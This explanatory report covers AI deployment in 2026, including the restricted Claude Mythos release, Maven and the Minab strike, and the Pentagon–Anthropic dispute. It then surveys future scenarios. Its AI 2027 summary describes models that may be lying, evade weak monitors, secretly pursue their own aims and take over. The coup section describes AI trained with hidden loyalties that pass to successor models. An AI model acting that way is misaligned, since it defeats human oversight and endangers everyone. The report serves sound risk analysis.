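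### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on the AI model Mythos. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, meaning to turn known flaws into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

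That difference matters because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. A working attack can help a defender, for example by convincing a software company that a flaw is serious, but it is usually more useful to an attacker. Epoch AI's review therefore supports Anthropic's decision to restrict access more clearly than the claim that Glasswing made software much safer. If other developers stayed on the earlier trend, they would have caught up by about November 2026, so the restriction could only provide temporary protection.

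Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept a similar arrangement in November, when it released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cyber security and biology, while organisations in cyber security or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. The safeguards might block legitimate security researchers as well as criminals, so a separate version for approved users lets the company be stricter with everyone else.

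Two months may be enough to fix a web browser that updates itself, but not a power station's control system, which operators may be able to update only during a planned shutdown. The NCSC warned in November that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that could find and exploit long-standing weaknesses. It expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

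In a case from October, an AI scan found a flaw that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. Developers confirmed the flaw and released repairs before announcing it publicly. The case shows that AI can help defenders find and fix a flaw in important software before disclosing it. It doesn't show whether defenders usually find flaws first, because attackers who find one first have good reason to keep quiet.

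### Maven and the school in Minab

Armed forces and intelligence agencies had adopted general-purpose models well before 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to experiment with AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The same article cites a report in +972 Magazine that the Israeli armed forces' use of GPT-4 increased twentyfold after the start of the Gaza war. That figure doesn't show how much of the use was for choosing targets rather than for translation or paperwork.

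In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a system called Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, uses AI to help military staff analyse intelligence and plan strikes. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

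Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

Several of these accounts could be true at once. If an old database listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the entry as designed and still helped cause the deaths. Officers might have made the same mistake without AI, as armed forces have in earlier wars. But they might also have noticed the mistake if they had been choosing fewer targets or trusted the system less.

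Final human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it has enough time and information to disagree. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers sharing the work around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target, which might be enough to look at a recent photograph but not to resolve conflicting intelligence. The actual time per target could be longer or shorter, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war.

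Investigators would need to know when someone last updated the information about the school, what Maven displayed, who received the warnings and how long the final review took. They could also test whether the system would have selected the building if its data had been up to date. The Minab strike shows that a terrible mistake can happen in a military operation that uses AI, but without that evidence it doesn't show whether AI caused the mistake or makes such mistakes more or less common.

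### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic asked the US government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to its security.

Two courts reached different conclusions about this treatment. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm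 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The government reasonably worries that an army can't depend on a system its supplier might alter or switch off during a battle. There is also a good argument that elected governments should decide how a country fights, because they are more accountable to voters than companies are. But a restriction agreed by contract before any fighting starts is very different from a hidden off switch, and a developer may know that its model is too unreliable to choose targets alone. Surveillance of a country's own citizens is a harder case, because the government would be deciding how far to limit its own power over voters.

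In practice, a developer has several ways to limit what a state does with its model, but each has a serious weakness:

- **A contract** can forbid particular uses, but only if the government agrees to it, and the developer may never learn of a violation.
- **Training** can teach a model to refuse some requests, but governments want versions that refuse less. Anthropic adapted its Claude Gov models, for example, so that they wouldn't reject documents with classified markings.
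- **Monitoring** can reveal misuse on a developer's own computers, but models for intelligence agencies typically run on secure servers with no connection to the public internet.
- **Refusing to sell** keeps a developer's model out of a project, but a competitor may supply another one. The Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals.

A developer has the most influence before it hands over the model, when its product is clearly better than the alternatives and the customer needs it. Afterwards, its position is more like Canada's after it supplied the reactor that India used to make plutonium. The appeals court's ruling reduces even that early influence, because a company that insists on keeping some control now risks an official label that could drive away other customers.

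The dispute could still affect military policy. Through it, other companies' staff and the public learned which uses the government refused to rule out, and Congress now has specific questions to settle. A law against domestic mass surveillance with AI, for example, would apply to any company's model, while Anthropic's restrictions could only have covered Claude.

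## Scenarios of how AI will be deployed

Records, experiments and case reports describe existing AI systems. To think about more powerful ones, people write scenarios, which are step-by-step stories about how AI might be developed and used. In some, companies automate AI research before most other work. In others, AI spreads only as fast as institutions can change, ordinary commercial use slowly takes away people's influence, or a small group uses AI to seize power. Some researchers would rather avoid all of these scenarios by building only limited kinds of AI.

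### What a scenario is for

Writing a scenario requires stating who does what and when, which lets other people check it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) compares its scenario to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which help players notice problems they would otherwise have missed, even though nobody expects a war to follow the game exactly. The team ran about 25 similar exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again.

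A detailed story is less likely than any of its parts. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of only about 11 per cent. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although their story can't happen without the break in relations.

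Still, a scenario's main idea can be right even if most of its details are wrong. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model in February 2027. If the theft has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a version of the story that could happen with or without it is more than three times as likely as one that requires it. The theft makes the Americans hurry, but automated AI research could be dangerous without it.

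### Companies automate AI research first

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models mainly to help with AI research so that it can stay ahead of China and its American rivals. By early 2026, AI lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone. In January 2027 the company has a model that triples the pace, and decides not to release it. By March, 200,000 copies of the next model, Agent-3, do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because of bottlenecks such as the time experiments take.

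In the scenario AI 2027, the dangerous step is when a company uses its model Agent-3 to help align the next model before anyone knows what goals Agent-3 has learned. As training continues, Agent-3 makes up data less often, but the staff can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. It works too fast for people to check, so a weaker model helps them supervise it. Later models secretly pursue their own aims. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and aligns its AI, but a small committee of company leaders and officials then controls the most powerful technology in the world.

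In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year but spent only about $19 billion on compute, while OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in the whole year. These were good predictions to make in April 2025, although a match is easier to find when one can choose which real company to compare with OpenBrain. The scenario's politics fit less well, since nothing in its story for 2026 resembles the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

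Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. At least one of those was correct, that America would control exports of AI chips. Even so, this record is a reason to trust *AI 2027*'s predictions about research speed more than those about governments.

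### The November 2026 forecast

The authors' forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that could match people generally, though their median dates were later. By the end of the year progress seemed slower, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo's forecast was around 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

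Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast dates again in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

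They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates gives late 2027.
- Extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate of AI's current effect, gives a median of February 2027.

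The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on the same evidence from one company. If METR has overestimated how much of the acceleration came from AI, several of the dates will be too early. The group's model had also been badly wrong three months earlier, when even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's report now implied.

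Small differences in growth rates also have large effects. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a method that extrapolates growth in the gain from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5. They will be nine times as fast in two years if the gain doubles every six months, or in three years if it doubles every nine months.

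The blogger thezvi is less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50 per cent, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives that year or only if it doesn't.

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow development of the most capable models, and an international agreement to follow. Their team has also written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that both comply, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful safety work.

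### AI spreads at the pace of institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and controlling it to become a growing share of human work.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and people changing how they work. Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. Narayanan's slides on the paper use large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters. A world where most software is made to suit one person would be a much later stage, because it would change how people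 get software.

The *Guide* says the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Governments, employers and professions therefore have many chances to influence the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In this scenario, harm comes from institutions that adapt badly, and it resembles the harm that earlier technologies caused, including accidents, misuse and inequality.

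This argument is weakest for AI research, because a company that uses its model to develop the next one is developing and deploying AI at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. That is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement would quickly transform hospitals, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned model that already has access to its developer's computers.

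The two have since paid more attention to self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. They think many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing jobs and rules often take only the obstacles seriously. Their new organisation, STABL, aims to take both seriously. For example, they accept that clinical trials could delay AI-designed drugs, but they want to ask how trials could become faster.

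They have also begun to test whether AI can do open-ended research, whose results are hard to score. In their first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers. Claude did better than human experts on *TasteVal*, but it was given a problem to solve. A paper also needs a question worth asking and an argument that convinces other researchers. If reviewers start to accept papers by AI agents, one of the main reasons to expect slow progress will no longer hold.

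Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a very weak claim, which makes it more likely to be true than a story about OpenBrain with specific dates, but also harder to refute. Fast progress in AI doesn't contradict it. Nor does a billion people using chatbots necessarily contradict it, since most of them ask for everyday help and few employers have reorganised around AI. The claim would clearly be wrong if AI had a huge effect on society before organisations had changed much.

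### Commercial use slowly removes human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to take over. Businesses and governments would keep replacing people with AI because it was cheaper or better. This could happen even if each decision looked sensible and each system did what its owner asked.

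Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and boycotts also help make institutions serve people, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, though people rarely notice it because it has always existed.

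At first people might grow richer while they lost influence. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and workers' share of income falls from 60 to 12 per cent. Workers would earn twice as much, but businesses would have much less reason to care what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy threefold, workers could afford only two-thirds as much of them as before, even with doubled incomes. In the extreme case, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy.

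Governments might become less responsive to their citizens for similar reasons. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same, and it would also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI systems could also change culture by continuing to spread a harmful ideology after it had ruined the people who believed in it. Until now, such ideologies have needed enough living followers to spread them.

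The state could tax AI and give people the money, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would leave people dependent on the state just as it stopped needing them. Shares in AI companies might protect their owners for a while, but wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power. English landowners lost much of their power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but leave out reactions that would slow the process. People strike, protest and elect new governments when they are losing something. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues don't say how strong such resistance would be, but they do discuss why it might fail. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the profits to lobby politicians, and a country that protects human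 jobs may fall behind one that doesn't.

The comparison with oil states is useful but limited. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. So a state can keep serving its people even when much of its money doesn't come from them, at least if it starts with strong institutions. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its government and defend it, so its example doesn't show what would happen if AI did that work.

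Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy's income goes to AI, how much money AI spends without supervision and how many major business decisions it makes. They would also track who produces popular culture and whether democratic decisions still affect policy. Few of these measurements exist. Stein found that agents' tools increasingly let them act and make payments, but that shows people delegating tasks, not yet losing the power to take them back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler route in which people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford to live. Unemployment and poverty figures would quickly show this happening, but they could stay low while people lost influence relative to AI.

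### A small group seizes power

Someone could also deliberately use AI to remove other people's influence. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that is better than top experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, says in its summary that leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use such AI for a coup, and warns that this could happen even in established democracies.

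The essential step is replacing people who might refuse to help with AI. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can disobey, resign or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent. If AI did most of the work and only ten people had to know, the chance would be 95 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real conspirators influence one another, but needing fewer people would still be an advantage.

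Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could openly build an AI workforce that obeyed only them. Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to one person, and an army or ministry could adopt them without knowing of that loyalty. A few officials could have sole access to the strongest models and use them to gain power gradually. Automated AI research would make the second danger worse, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the models it helped to train.

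The report's safeguards are rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for more than one group to the best systems. Governments would also buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Wider access makes a coup harder, but it also gives thieves and careless users more opportunities.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why people disagree about whom to guard against. Mass surveillance would help leaders who wanted to stay in power, and influence over the armed forces' AI would help a company with political ambitions. Each side has identified a way for the other to gain too much power, though neither side's position is evidence of a plot. Having several AI suppliers and independent audits would help reduce both risks.

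Seeing few incidents is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because the systems Davidson and colleagues describe may not exist yet and a competent plotter would hide. It is easier to check whether safeguards exist. A country that lets one company run its police, intelligence and military systems without outside audits is taking a risk, even if no one plans to exploit the arrangement.

### Deliberately limited AI

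Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build a "Scientist AI" instead of more capable agents. It would form theories about the world from data, use them to answer questions, and estimate how uncertain each answer was. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimated how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm and blocked the action if the risk was too high.

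Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a related proposal the same year in *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad ability and great intelligence in one system. Tool AI would have at most two of these. Examples include a highly intelligent system that only designs proteins and an autonomous car that only drives. Aguirre would enforce this with limits on computing power and strict legal liability for systems that combine all three.

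Competitors would have strong reasons to build agents anyway. Customers want AI that does the work for them, and Stein's records show that developers are giving AI more tools for this. An agent may also be easy to make from a system that only answers questions. A programmer could write a program that repeatedly queries the system for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action.

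This objection is strong against a company that limits itself alone, but weaker against limits that governments enforce on everyone. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of chips, which are easier to track than code. Even if rivals ignored the proposal, any company could use the guardrail to check its own agents. But a leader with sole access to a safe answering machine could still ask it how to defeat an opponent.

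### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | First main use | Who controls the AI | Step that leads to harm | Signs for it | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research first | Research inside AI companies | A few developers and perhaps their governments | A misaligned model helps to build its successor | AI leads most research, progress keeps accelerating, the best models stay in-house | Progress levels off, AI remains poor at open-ended research |
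| Normal technology | Ordinary work, at different speeds in different industries | Many people and organisations | Institutions adapt badly | Long delays between new abilities and changes in how people work | Huge effects before organisations have changed much |
| Gradual disempowerment | Ordinary work, culture and government | Businesses and states, then increasingly nobody | Institutions stop needing people | Workers' share of income falls, AI makes major decisions without review | People keep their income and political influence as AI takes over work |
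| AI-enabled coup | Military, security and government work | A company leader, head of state or senior officer | AI replaces people who could refuse orders | One supplier, secret access, hidden loyalties | Several suppliers, shared access, thorough audits |
| Limited AI | Science and specialised tools | Developers who accept or must obey limits | Someone builds powerful agents anyway | Governments enforce limits, customers accept tools | Customers and armed forces keep switching to agents |

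These scenarios can happen together. A company could automate AI research in secret while hospitals took decades to adapt, and whoever controlled the resulting models could then attempt a coup. A slow loss of workers' influence could make the coup easier, because a general strike would no longer stop the economy. Adding up the probabilities of each scenario would therefore count some futures twice.

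### What forecasters were asked

Forecasts of AI usually concern what it will be able to do, not what people will use it for. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking them to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than the future of work.

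That survey is now three years old, and AI has improved faster than many researchers expected, but the survey's lesson about wording still applies. Lifland and colleagues' two milestones are more useful for comparing uses, because one concerns AI research and the other all office work. Their forecasts imply that AI will be able to replace researchers first and do other office work soon after. Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order. Neither forecast covers how quickly employers would start using AI once it was able to do the work.

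A few forecasts include both a use of AI and its consequences. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand control of the world to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected this to happen mostly by automating enough industries to keep an economy going without people. According to thezvi, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over much faster, within 6 to 12 months. Both forecasts are the judgements of well-informed people, and they depend on guesses about how everyone else will react.

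### Measurable facts and human choices

Some of the disagreement should shrink within a year or two. METR can repeat its study of Anthropic to see whether progress has kept accelerating. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test with better models. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, Lifland and colleagues' main forecast will have been wrong. Economists can track whether workers' share of income falls as businesses adopt agents, though a small change could have other causes.

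Other questions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. Nobody can tell from today's records whether a leading company would stop after a serious warning, or whether the United States and China would keep an agreement to slow down. Soldiers have refused orders in the past, but we can't infer from that whether an army would insist on keeping enough human soldiers for refusal to matter. Voters have defended their wages before, but they have never had to do so when employers didn't need their work.

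Forecasts can also change these choices. Jedlička compares AI to a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. If governments believe superintelligence is a year away, they might agree to a pause or race to get it first. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. The scenario aims to predict the future accurately, but if its warning leads to a treaty, the disaster it describes may never happen and the forecast will look wrong.
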